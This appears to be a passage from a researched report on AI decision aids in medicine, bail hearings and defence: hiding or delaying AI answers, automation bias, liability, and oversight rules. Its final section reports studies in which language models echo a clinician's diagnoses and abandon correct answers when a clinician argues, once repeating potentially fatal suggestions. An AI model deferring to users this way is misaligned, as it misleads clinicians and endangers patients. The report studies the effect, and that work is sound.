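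The absence of an answer can also mislead the operator. If software leaves a mammogram unmarked, the radiologist may assume it found nothing when it actually abstained. A selective aid therefore needs a separate signal for abstaining.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI's silence affects people's response to its later advice. In their online experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each time, they answered, saw the AI's response, and then kept or changed their answer. One group received advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation.

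| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% by self-rated financial skill | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

The small drop among the less confident participants could easily be due to chance. The rise among the self-rated experts is better described as avoiding the fall seen in experts whose adviser always gave a recommendation. When their first answers were wrong, those experts accepted 56.7% of its recommendations early on and 41.4% later, while experts whose adviser sometimes gave no recommendation accepted 60.6% early on and 67.2% later.

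The researchers think the aid's silence spared the experts some of the effort of weighing advice against their own opinion. These participants did report about 20% less mental burden, but in the statistical analysis this accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained. The "experts" were members of the public who considered themselves skilled, and their actual accuracy made no difference to the effect.

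The AI's advice in this experiment was always sound, and the researchers chose the silent cases at random. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of silence, but it left no errors to hide, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding probable errors would protect trust further. Hiding them could also reduce trust. If the aid has low confidence in the same cases that its operators are unsure about, it would give no answer just when they wanted help.

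### What operators find out anyway

Hiding errors achieves little if operators learn about them in other ways. Students in the laboratory could sometimes work out a hidden answer from the feedback, but operators in the field have less information. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research showing that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out. Even when operators learn the outcome, they can't tell from it what the hidden aid had answered. A radiologist who learns that a patient had cancer after all still doesn't know whether the software detected it.

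So operators may be able to infer less about the aid's answers from outcomes alone than the argument requires. But this does little to help anyone who wants to hide those answers, because the same delays make it hard to give operators the running score that made hiding work in the experiment.

Colleagues are a more serious way for the aid's answers to get out, especially in double reading, where arbitrators see the aid mostly when it disagrees with someone. Those cases can be unrepresentative, as the eye study by Baek and colleagues shows. For retinal vein occlusion, a blockage in a vein of the retina, the AI was right on about 93% of the photographs. It disagreed with the first human reader on about 500 of the 6,881, and about 490 of those disagreements were false alarms by the AI. An arbitrator who saw only the disputed photographs would conclude that the AI was nearly always wrong.

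An arbitrator like that might well start to dismiss the AI's warnings, including the rare correct ones. According to Sossavi and colleagues, a later analysis of ScreenTrustCAD suggests that consensus discussions gave less weight to the AI's flags than to the radiologists'. The analysis doesn't show that the arbitrators' skewed experience was the cause, and they may simply have known that the AI raised more false alarms. But if radiologists in a department take turns as readers and arbitrators, or talk informally, they will hear mostly about the AI's failures, and its reputation will suffer even if its answers are hidden at the first reading. A department that hides individual answers would do well to tell arbitrators how often the AI is right on the cases nobody disputes.

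### Noticing that the aid has got worse

The detector in the soldier-detection experiments never changed, but an aid in the field may get worse when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. Permanently hiding the aid's answers would prevent the operator from noticing a sudden failure, such as the software starting to mark every image, that they could otherwise catch within a shift.

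An operator who seldom learns the right answers would struggle to notice a slow decline in an aid's accuracy, even with every answer on the screen. A fall from 90% to 85%, for example, adds one error in every 20 cases. Someone who records the aid's answers and compares them with outcomes has a better chance of noticing the decline, and that person doesn't have to be the operator. Records can help even before the outcomes arrive. In independent double reading, a jump in the rate of disagreement suggests that something has changed, although it may be the readers or the patients rather than the aid.

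Organisations can also check an aid this way before anyone relies on it. In silent running, also called shadow mode, the aid processes live cases and the organisation stores its answers without showing them to anyone who makes decisions. Analysts later compare the stored answers with what the operators decided and with what happened. This takes staff time, and operators go without any help the aid could have given in the meantime. Silent running can show that an aid does worse on local cases than its maker promised, but not how operators will respond to the aid, since none of them has seen its answers.

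Randomised withholding can answer both questions, because it hides the aid's answers in some cases and shows them in others. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a defendant's age and criminal record to predict behaviour before trial. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. Further rules turn these into a recommendation. The court can release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or demand cash bail.

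The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a randomly chosen half of the hearings, the commissioner who made the decision and the prosecution and defence lawyers received a printout of the assessment. There was no printout in the other half, according to a county memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The county told defendants that they were part of a study.

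Researchers could still calculate the recommendation for the hearings without a printout, so this half of the trial also served as a silent run. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial, about 40% of the total. When the court was not shown a recommendation, its decision differed from the formula's recommendation in 30% of cases, and in about two-thirds of those the formula was harsher. Showing the recommendation increased agreement by 5 to 6 percentage points.

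It was harder to find out whether the decisions got better. Releasing a defendant without bail was a good decision if the defendant then committed no crime, but when the court demands cash bail, nobody can know how the defendant would have behaved without it. Randomisation helps because both halves of the trial should contain about the same number of defendants who would have stayed out of trouble. If courts with the printout released 30 more of these people than courts without it, they must have demanded unnecessary bail from about 30 fewer. The researchers could therefore compare the number of mistakes in the two halves without knowing the total in either.

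The study found no significant improvement in accuracy from showing the recommendation. In its analysis, the best rule for helping the court predict new crimes would withhold the recommendation from the great majority of hearings and show it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the formula had flagged a risk of violence. Compared with never showing the recommendation, this rule would reduce the rate of mistaken decisions by only about one percentage point.

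The final results, published in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), agree with this. The printout did influence commissioners. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, they gave a signature bond to 45% when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of defendants in the printout group were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

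One likely reason is that the assessment did not sort defendants well. Those with high and low scores for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. The analysts found this by comparing stored scores with outcomes, without needing a commissioner to notice it. Another possible reason is that bail made little difference. The researchers estimated that it could have deterred only about 5% of defendants. If so, even an excellent score would have changed few outcomes. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a newer randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah, which may help to show whether Dane County was unusual.

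Withholding the score from half of the hearings did no measurable harm, but only because the score was so little use. With a better aid, each withheld answer could lead to a wrong decision that the aid would have prevented, and the organisation cannot know in advance how good its aid is. The evidence was also slow to arrive. The researchers followed defendants for two years after the last hearings in the trial and delivered their final report in January 2024. By then, the county had been printing the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody for four years.

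## Who answers for a warning that was not shown

An organisation would find it harder to defend hiding an aid's output from the decision-maker if the aid were more useful than Dane County's risk score.

Suppose a single radiologist reads each mammogram at a hospital. The hospital runs software on every image but never shows the radiologist the software's marks. The software marks a mass in a woman's left breast, but the radiologist sees nothing wrong and sends her home. A year later she has an advanced cancer in the same place, and her lawyer finds the dated mark on the hospital's server.

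### The radiologist, the hospital and the maker

Nobody can fairly blame the radiologist for ignoring a mark that the hospital kept off the screen, but the radiologist still has to answer for their own reading. The test is whether a reasonably careful colleague, working without the software, would have found the mass. That is hard to judge once everyone knows where to look. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who wrote about malpractice. He warned that lay jurors who can see an abnormality for themselves are not easily convinced to excuse someone trained and paid to find it. The stored mark makes the miss look worse, because it shows that software could detect the mass at the time.

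American law tends to consider the radiologist's responsibility first. Jonathan Mezrich, a radiologist with a law degree, explains in a Health Imaging article that the law treats a decision aid as the radiologist's instrument, not a colleague. But this radiologist had no chance to use the aid, which shifts attention to the hospital.

The hospital may be liable for its radiologist's mistake in any case, but it also bought the software, ran it and decided to hide the marks. Its best defence is that showing them would have made its radiologists worse overall, because they would have followed too many wrong ones. If that is true, every woman had a better chance with the marks hidden, including the one whose cancer the radiologist missed.

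The hospital would need evidence for this from its own readers. It would also have to show that hiding the marks from everyone was better than showing them to the radiologist after the first reading was recorded, or sending them to a second reader. Few hospitals could show this. Either alternative would have left the first reading uninfluenced and still let someone see the mark and call the woman back.

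The hospital might also say, with some justification, that it never knew about the tumour, since a mark is not a diagnosis. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, researchers compared software with the finished reports on 25,104 chest X-rays and found 5,289 disagreements. An outside radiologist reviewed them all and judged that the original report had missed a relevant finding in only 47. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the software and the report differed in 546 of 650 scans, and the radiologist who reviewed the differences sided with the report in all but two. Most of the hidden marks a hospital stores are therefore false alarms, and it can't tell which ones matter without checking them.

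But looking can be quick. The outside radiologist needed less than five hours for all 5,289 X-rays, or about six minutes per relevant finding, though at roughly three seconds a case they may have dismissed some real ones. If checking hidden mammogram marks took similarly little time, not knowing would be a poor excuse.

The maker is in the best position of the three, because its software found the tumour. If the hospital switched off the display against the maker's instructions, the maker can point to that. The maker would be more exposed if the product itself hid the mark, as a selective aid might if it withholds answers that its designers expect to do harm. The woman's lawyer would then want to know which rule suppressed the mark and how the maker had tested it. Radiologists disagree about the maker's share of responsibility. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist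 burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a harmful AI result, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Hiding warnings from baggage screeners would be harder to excuse than hiding marks in a hospital, because a hospital can review the hidden marks the next day and telephone a patient, while an airport that waited until the next day would be too late to stop the bag from flying.

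### What the rules require of the person in charge

The main European and American rules on human oversight do not mention hiding an aid's answers. They leave room for delaying those answers, but they presuppose that someone with the authority to change a decision can see the aid's output before the decision takes effect.

In the European Union, the relevant rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated in July 2026, mostly concerns how providers design these systems. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

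- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the possibility of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in policing and employment, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

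Hiding a system's output from everyone while still acting on it would conflict with Article 14, because nobody can interpret or reverse an output they never see. The hospital would be doing this if it adopted all the software's readings without anyone checking them. But the overseer need not be the person who gives the first answer, so a hospital could hide the marks from its first reader if an arbitrator saw them in time. Delayed display also seems acceptable, because the Article does not specify whether the overseer must see the evidence or the output first. It may even serve the purpose of the clause on automation bias better than minimal compliance with that clause, since an employer could plausibly comply by giving a warning in a training session and leaving the screen unchanged.

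The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. They need to know what the match is to verify it, so it cannot stay hidden from them permanently. An organisation could still keep each person's conclusion from the other, or ask them to compare the two faces before they learn how confident the system was. A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the two-person rule does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

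The US rule has a different purpose, which is to define which software for clinicians is not legally a medical device and so escapes device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is final guidance on this question. It is not binding, but it interprets a binding statute with four criteria, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces in a transcript of the version issued on 29 January. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, and it must support or make recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

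The FDA recommends meeting this last criterion with a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the software. It also recommends telling the professional what is known and unknown about the individual patient, such as a missing test result.

Mammogram software fails the first criterion because it analyses images. It remains a regulated device however clearly it shows the basis for its marks, so the FDA's test of independent review does not settle whether the hospital in the example could hide them. The test matters for, say, a program that recommends an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history. A doctor who never saw the recommendation could not review its basis, and the program would not be supporting their decision. The four criteria would not rule out showing the recommendation after the doctor had formed their own view.

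A long delay could be a problem, though. In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the last criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack may escape regulation, while one that predicts an attack in the next 24 hours may not. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse when people must act urgently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not defined "time critical", so a designer who delays an answer cannot be sure how much time the clinician must have left.

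The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* states that radiologists should know when a tool has run and produced an output during their work. A hospital could follow this guidance and still delay showing the output, for instance by first telling the radiologist only that a result is waiting. The guidance also leaves responsibility for patient care with the practice and the radiologist, although the College cautions that such documents do not set a legal standard of care.

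### What mock jurors expect

Radiologists may worry more about juries than about regulators. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented malpractice cases, one about a missed brain bleed and the other about an abnormality in the chest. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI, and the other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes.

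*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) reports that, in the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had missed the bleed without AI. Half did so when the AI had also missed it, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. When both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear was wrong reduced support for the patient from half to a third.

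Bernstein's team then varied the radiologist's workflow. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with the AI's result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

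The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the 22-point difference comes from the procedure alone. Perhaps the first reading, though it did not help the patient, persuaded participants that the radiologist had used independent judgement.

Neither experiment included a case in which the hospital had hidden a mark. If jurors treated the radiologist in that case like one who had no AI, the figure might be near 56%, but they might be angrier with the hospital. The participants also answered alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another.

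The same pressure appears with treatment advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. The researchers analysed ratings from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on appointed medical experts instead of juries.

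On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, the Americans rated a physician's decision to accept the AI's advice to use the standard dose at 5.45, and a decision to reject it at 4.74. Both German groups showed a similar pattern. But the physician who rejected the advice also departed from standard care, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the AI. Comparing two physicians who both gave the unusual dose is more informative. The Americans rated that decision 5.16 when the AI had advised the unusual dose and 4.74 when it had advised the standard one. German physicians also judged the decision more reasonable when it followed the AI's advice, but German laypeople hardly distinguished between the two cases.

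When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants in all three groups rated accepting and rejecting its advice about the same. So accepting the AI's advice never made a physician look clearly worse, but rejecting it sometimes did. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had found the same pattern among Americans in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021).

Anyone who expects to face such judgements has a reason to follow the aid even when their own view is better. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a mark may be sued over a missed cancer, while one who follows a false alarm usually just orders an extra test. Following a mark they believe to be wrong would be an intent error, which feedback about accuracy would not correct.

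### Whether to keep the record

Employers face a similar temptation to leave an aid's output out of their records. In 2013, Mezrich and Eliot Siegel surveyed radiologists about earlier software that marked mammograms. *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* (Ridley, 2015) reports that 72% of the 47 respondents rarely or never stored the marks, and 81% worried that storing them would lead to more lawsuits or greater liability.

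Berlin thought radiologists should discard the marks. He compared them to an informal chat with a colleague, which nobody has to record. Siegel and Mezrich replied that radiologists bill for the software but not for chats, and that a hospital would struggle to explain in court why it had thrown away information used in a diagnosis. Their argument seems better, and it is stronger still for hidden marks, because the stored copy is the only way to find out whether hiding them was a mistake.

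Professional guidance has since come closer to their view. The American College of Radiology now advises practices to log when radiologists accept, reject or override an AI output. Hugh Harvey, an NHS radiologist quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, says that if such a log shows an employer that every radiologist keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI probably has a problem, but if only one does, the problem may be that radiologist.

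A radiologist who knows this has one more reason to agree with the AI, which could distort the log. Assess-AI, a registry described in the American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), measures how often an AI's outputs match the findings in radiologists' reports. If radiologists start following the AI to protect themselves, the match rate will rise without any improvement in the AI. Employers can reduce this risk by also storing what the radiologist thought before seeing the output.

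### When a trial may withhold answers

Researchers lawfully withhold aids' answers in randomised and silent trials, with an ethics committee's approval, so the woman's case does not show that withholding is always wrong. Several conditions distinguish these trials from the hospital's policy.

A study should hide an aid's answers only if there is real doubt about whether showing them would help. That doubt can remain even when the aid is accurate, because operators may use it badly, but good evidence that showing its answers saves lives would remove it. People whose cases go without the aid must get the usual standard of care, as they did in the MASAI breast-screening trial. An independent committee should review the plan beforehand and decide what to tell the people affected and whether they must consent.

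A silent trial also needs a plan for warnings that turn out to be right. The simplest is to use old cases with known outcomes, or to test the aid on a system cut off from patient care, which the College's guidance allows for. If the cases are live, someone outside the reading team can check disagreements between the aid and the radiologist soon after each report is final, while there is still time to call a patient back. The comparison remains valid because the radiologist's unaided answer is already on file, as long as researchers don't credit the radiologist with cancers that the check found.

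Finally, the trial needs an end date and a rule for stopping early. The College advises practices to decide who may take a failing tool offline. A trial that withholds a tool's answers also needs someone with the authority to start showing them, because the doubt that justified hiding them may be resolved before the planned end.

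## Showing the aid's answer only after the operator has answered

A hospital that permanently hides its software's marks from the radiologist may have a stored warning that nobody saw in time. Delayed display avoids this problem because the radiologist sees every mark before the patient gets her result. It is also the closest workable alternative to hiding when a single operator decides each case.

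The operator looks at the case and records an answer and their confidence in it. The software shows the aid's answer only after that, and the operator decides whether to keep or change their own. The software should lock the first answer. Otherwise, an operator could overwrite it after seeing the aid's, and there would be no record of the change. Storing the first answer also lets the hospital tell misuse of the aid from disuse.

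The confidence rating matters most when the operator and the aid disagree. Suppose an aid is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, and its mistakes are independent of the radiologist's. If a radiologist is 70% sure that a mammogram is normal and the aid then marks it as abnormal, the chance that the aid is right is 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. If the radiologist was 90% sure, the chance is only about 31%. Nobody should apply this formula mechanically, because people often misjudge how sure they ought to be and a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. But recording the rating before seeing the mark makes it harder for radiologists to pretend afterwards that they were less sure than they were.

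Delayed display prevents automation bias in the operator's first answer, because the operator cannot copy an answer they haven't seen, but the aid can still bias the final answer. For example, a radiologist who correctly calls a mammogram normal may change their mind when the aid then wrongly marks an area as suspicious.

The delay also doesn't protect the aid's reputation, because the operator still sees every obvious error. The students in the coupon experiments worked with delayed display, and most of those with a much better aid still chose their own decisions. An organisation that adopts delayed display to correct misuse could therefore end up with disuse.

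### Trials of who answers first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians proposed three diagnoses with evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis, and recommended up to three next steps. The aid was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's.

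In the AI-first group, 27 physicians read the AI's analysis before giving their own. The 43 physicians in the AI-second group first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and kept or revised their answers.

The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the AI-second group 82%. Before consulting the AI, the AI-second group had scored 75% with conventional resources alone. Both orders were clearly better than working without AI, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.7-point advantage for AI second to a 7.6-point advantage for AI first. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so the result does not show that the two orders are equally good. Still, a large benefit from answering first looks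 unlikely, at least for this AI and these cases.

On one secondary outcome, the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). These decisions matter most to a patient. The groups scored about the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The researchers examined several secondary outcomes and call the trial exploratory, so one result of this strength is only weak evidence for showing the AI's answer first.

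The AI also did very well on these cases by itself, averaging 87%, at least as high as either group of physicians. Delayed display is meant to stop people from copying an aid's mistakes, and this aid made few. A trial with a weaker aid, or one with planted errors, would be a fairer test of the delay.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, by Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), used harder cases: 82 reports of rare hormonal and metabolic disorders. The aid was PULSE, a medical language model that searches the research literature. In what the researchers call the serial arrangement, five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then reviewed PULSE's suggestions. In the concurrent arrangement, three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start.

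The two groups were similarly accurate. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 48% to 56% of cases in the serial group and 45% to 62% in the concurrent group. PULSE alone was right in 57% of cases, and junior specialists working without it were right in about 35%.

Physicians in the serial group ended up matching PULSE more closely than those in the concurrent group. Only one of the two, physician or PULSE, was right in 6% to 15% of cases in the serial group, depending on the physician, compared with 12% to 37% in the concurrent group. If answering first kept people's judgement independent, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps specialists who had just struggled with a rare disease were glad to accept a specific suggestion, while those who had PULSE from the start treated it as one more source of information.

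This is weak evidence, because the groups were tiny and contained different people with different levels of training. But it suggests that operators' final answers may not be independent of the aid even when their first answers are.

### How strongly the aid pulls the final answer

Diagnoses are hard to average, so it is difficult to measure how far a physician has moved towards the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a task with a numerical answer. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen.

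This study shows how people combine an opinion they have already formed with an aid's. In the researchers' statistical model, the participant's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 in the final estimate, and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The study did not strictly test delayed display, because participants gave their two answers two weeks apart and could see the AI's estimate throughout the second round.

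A pull of this size can matter a great deal near a cut-off. The researchers scored answers by whether they fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common type of DNA sequencing. If a pathologist's first estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%, those weights give a final estimate of about 29%. If the pathologist was right, the laboratory may test a sample with too few tumour cells and miss a mutation that would have changed the patient's treatment.

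In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, participants moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with the AI. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all aided estimates. Some of those 38 changes might have happened without the AI, since people who judge the same image twice don't always give the same answer.

Even so, the AI made the estimates more accurate on average. When participants had no time limit, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Combining two imperfect estimates tends to reduce the average error, even when it moves some good estimates across a threshold.

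Half of the estimates had a ten-second limit. With the limit, the weight participants gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight they gave their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. They changed correct answers to wrong ones no more often, but when they did, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 without the limit. A clinic that gives its staff ample time for the first answer but rushes the revision may therefore lose some of the benefit of delaying the AI's answer.

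Soldiers often have to decide even faster. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

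In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. Among trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjustment for differences such as skill and experience with AI.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%. These figures seem to overstate disuse by including people who had no need to switch. About half of the trials had correct advice, so 44.4% of all trials means that cadets were counted as rejecting almost nine in ten correct recommendations. Yet they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice. In most of these trials, they had probably already given the right answer and kept it, so there was no reliance to measure.

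The figures for wrong advice are more informative, but they do not show that answering first protected the cadets, because everyone in the experiment answered before seeing the advice. Members of the public had scored only 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to stand by their own answers. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, perhaps because of their training.

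Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. This information made little difference to the public.

### Slower decisions, stubbornness and empty first answers

An operator who has to answer before seeing the aid's answer takes longer. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent an average of 688 seconds on each case when the AI came second and 631 seconds when it came first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six physicians who did not always follow the procedure raises the AI-second average to 723 seconds and the gap to about a minute and a half. This gap may be closer to the extra time the procedure actually takes, but all six were in the AI-second group, so excluding them makes the comparison less fair.

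A minute and a half is acceptable for a difficult diagnosis but too long for responding to an incoming missile. It would also be a long time for a baggage screener with a queue of passengers. Where operators already record an answer for every case, as in screening programmes with two independent readers, the first answer adds no work and only the revision takes extra time.

People may also stick to an answer once they have given it. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people usually kept a wrong first answer even when the AI's advice was right. The pathology staff also gave their own first estimates slightly more weight than the AI's.

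But the specialists who reviewed PULSE's suggestions after answering alone were not stubborn. By the end, they were still wrong in only a few cases where PULSE was right. They had been wrong about most of these cases on their own, so they may have had less pride to protect, or a more realistic view of their chances. None of these experiments shows how much of the stubbornness comes from writing an answer down, and a person who has silently made up their mind may be just as hard to persuade.

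The most awkward problem is that the first answer can become a formality. If only the final answer counts, an operator who expects to follow the aid has no reason to work hard on the first one. They can click "normal" and examine the case only after seeing the aid's answer. The hospital's records will then wrongly list that click as an independent reading.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain this kind of temptation with a simple model. A person sees an aid's answer and chooses between accepting it and working the case out alone. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working alone takes effort worth λ. Let P<sub>AI</sub> be the chance that the aid is right and P<sub>H</sub> the chance that the person would be right alone. Accepting the aid's answer is worth P<sub>AI</sub>γ − (1 − P<sub>AI</sub>)β, and working alone is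 worth P<sub>H</sub>γ − (1 − P<sub>H</sub>)β − λ. A rational person therefore accepts whenever

P<sub>AI</sub> ≥ P<sub>H</sub> − λ/(γ + β).

If the reward and the penalty are both 1 and the effort is 0.2, the last term is 0.1. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone will then accept the answer of any aid that is right at least 70% of the time. They know they would do better alone, but the improvement isn't worth the effort, so they make an intent error.

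A bonus θ for correct independent answers can offset the effort of working alone. It raises the expected value of working alone by P<sub>H</sub>θ, which equals the effort λ when θ = λ/P<sub>H</sub>. In the example, θ = 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.

Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or opened another screen to classify the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence whenever they classified an image correctly themselves. The third group also earned 3 pence, but their bonus was 6 pence and was available only when the AI's confidence was low.

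| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to classify the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images that people classify better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The flat bonus mostly rewarded people for entering the AI's answer on the next screen instead of accepting it directly. Some of them must have agreed with the AI after examining the image properly, but several admitted that they had done it for the money. Accuracy fell slightly. The targeted bonus also encouraged some copying, but it improved accuracy where the AI was weak. Participants offered this bonus got through fewer images and found the work more demanding.

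Everyone saw the AI's answer before deciding whether to work alone, so this was not delayed display. Delayed display would have made copying impossible, but would not have made anyone think harder. If an employer pays or praises staff just for recording a first answer, some of those answers will be worthless. Rewarding *correct* first answers would be better, especially on the kinds of cases where the aid often fails. An easier check is to look for operators whose first answers take only a second or two, or are almost always the same.

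### When the aid sees the operator's answer

Even a careful first answer is of limited use if the aid receives it before producing its own. Software that marks mammograms analyses only the image, but a language model responds to everything in the conversation, including the physician's opinion. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it did not reliably do so.

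The researchers checked 29 cases from each group. When the AI had received the physician's answers, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. In matching cases where it had received only the case description, its list contained all three 3% of the time. A physician whose diagnoses appear in the AI's list will take this as confirmation, although the AI may only be repeating them. Giving the AI the physician's answers may also have put the AI-second group at a disadvantage, because its second opinion was less independent than the trial intended.

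Many of the same researchers studied the problem on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They ran 21 variants of eight language models on 61 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each model analysed each case alone, then again with a clinician's reasoning attached. After seeing an expert's reasoning, the models shared at least three diagnoses with the expert in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8%.

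Expert input made the models an average of 20.4 percentage points more likely to list the correct diagnosis. Some of this improvement was probably repetition, because the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis. When the researchers attached misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, the models were 5.4 points less likely to list it than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while the rate for Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, barely changed.

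So a physician who is on the wrong track may get a worse answer from the AI than it would have given from the case alone. The models also repeated harmful suggestions. GPT-4o repeated, at least once, 78% of the misleading next steps that reviewers thought could lead to a patient's death.

Arguing with the AI afterwards does not reliably help. When GPT-4o had the wrong diagnosis and a clinician argued for the right one, it always changed its answer. But when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, it switched to the wrong one 97% of the time, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. Variants of GPT-5 that reasoned at length rarely gave up a right answer (6% to 7% of the time), but they accepted a correction in only about 27% of cases where they were wrong. Newer models may behave differently, and a hospital would have to test the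 one it uses.

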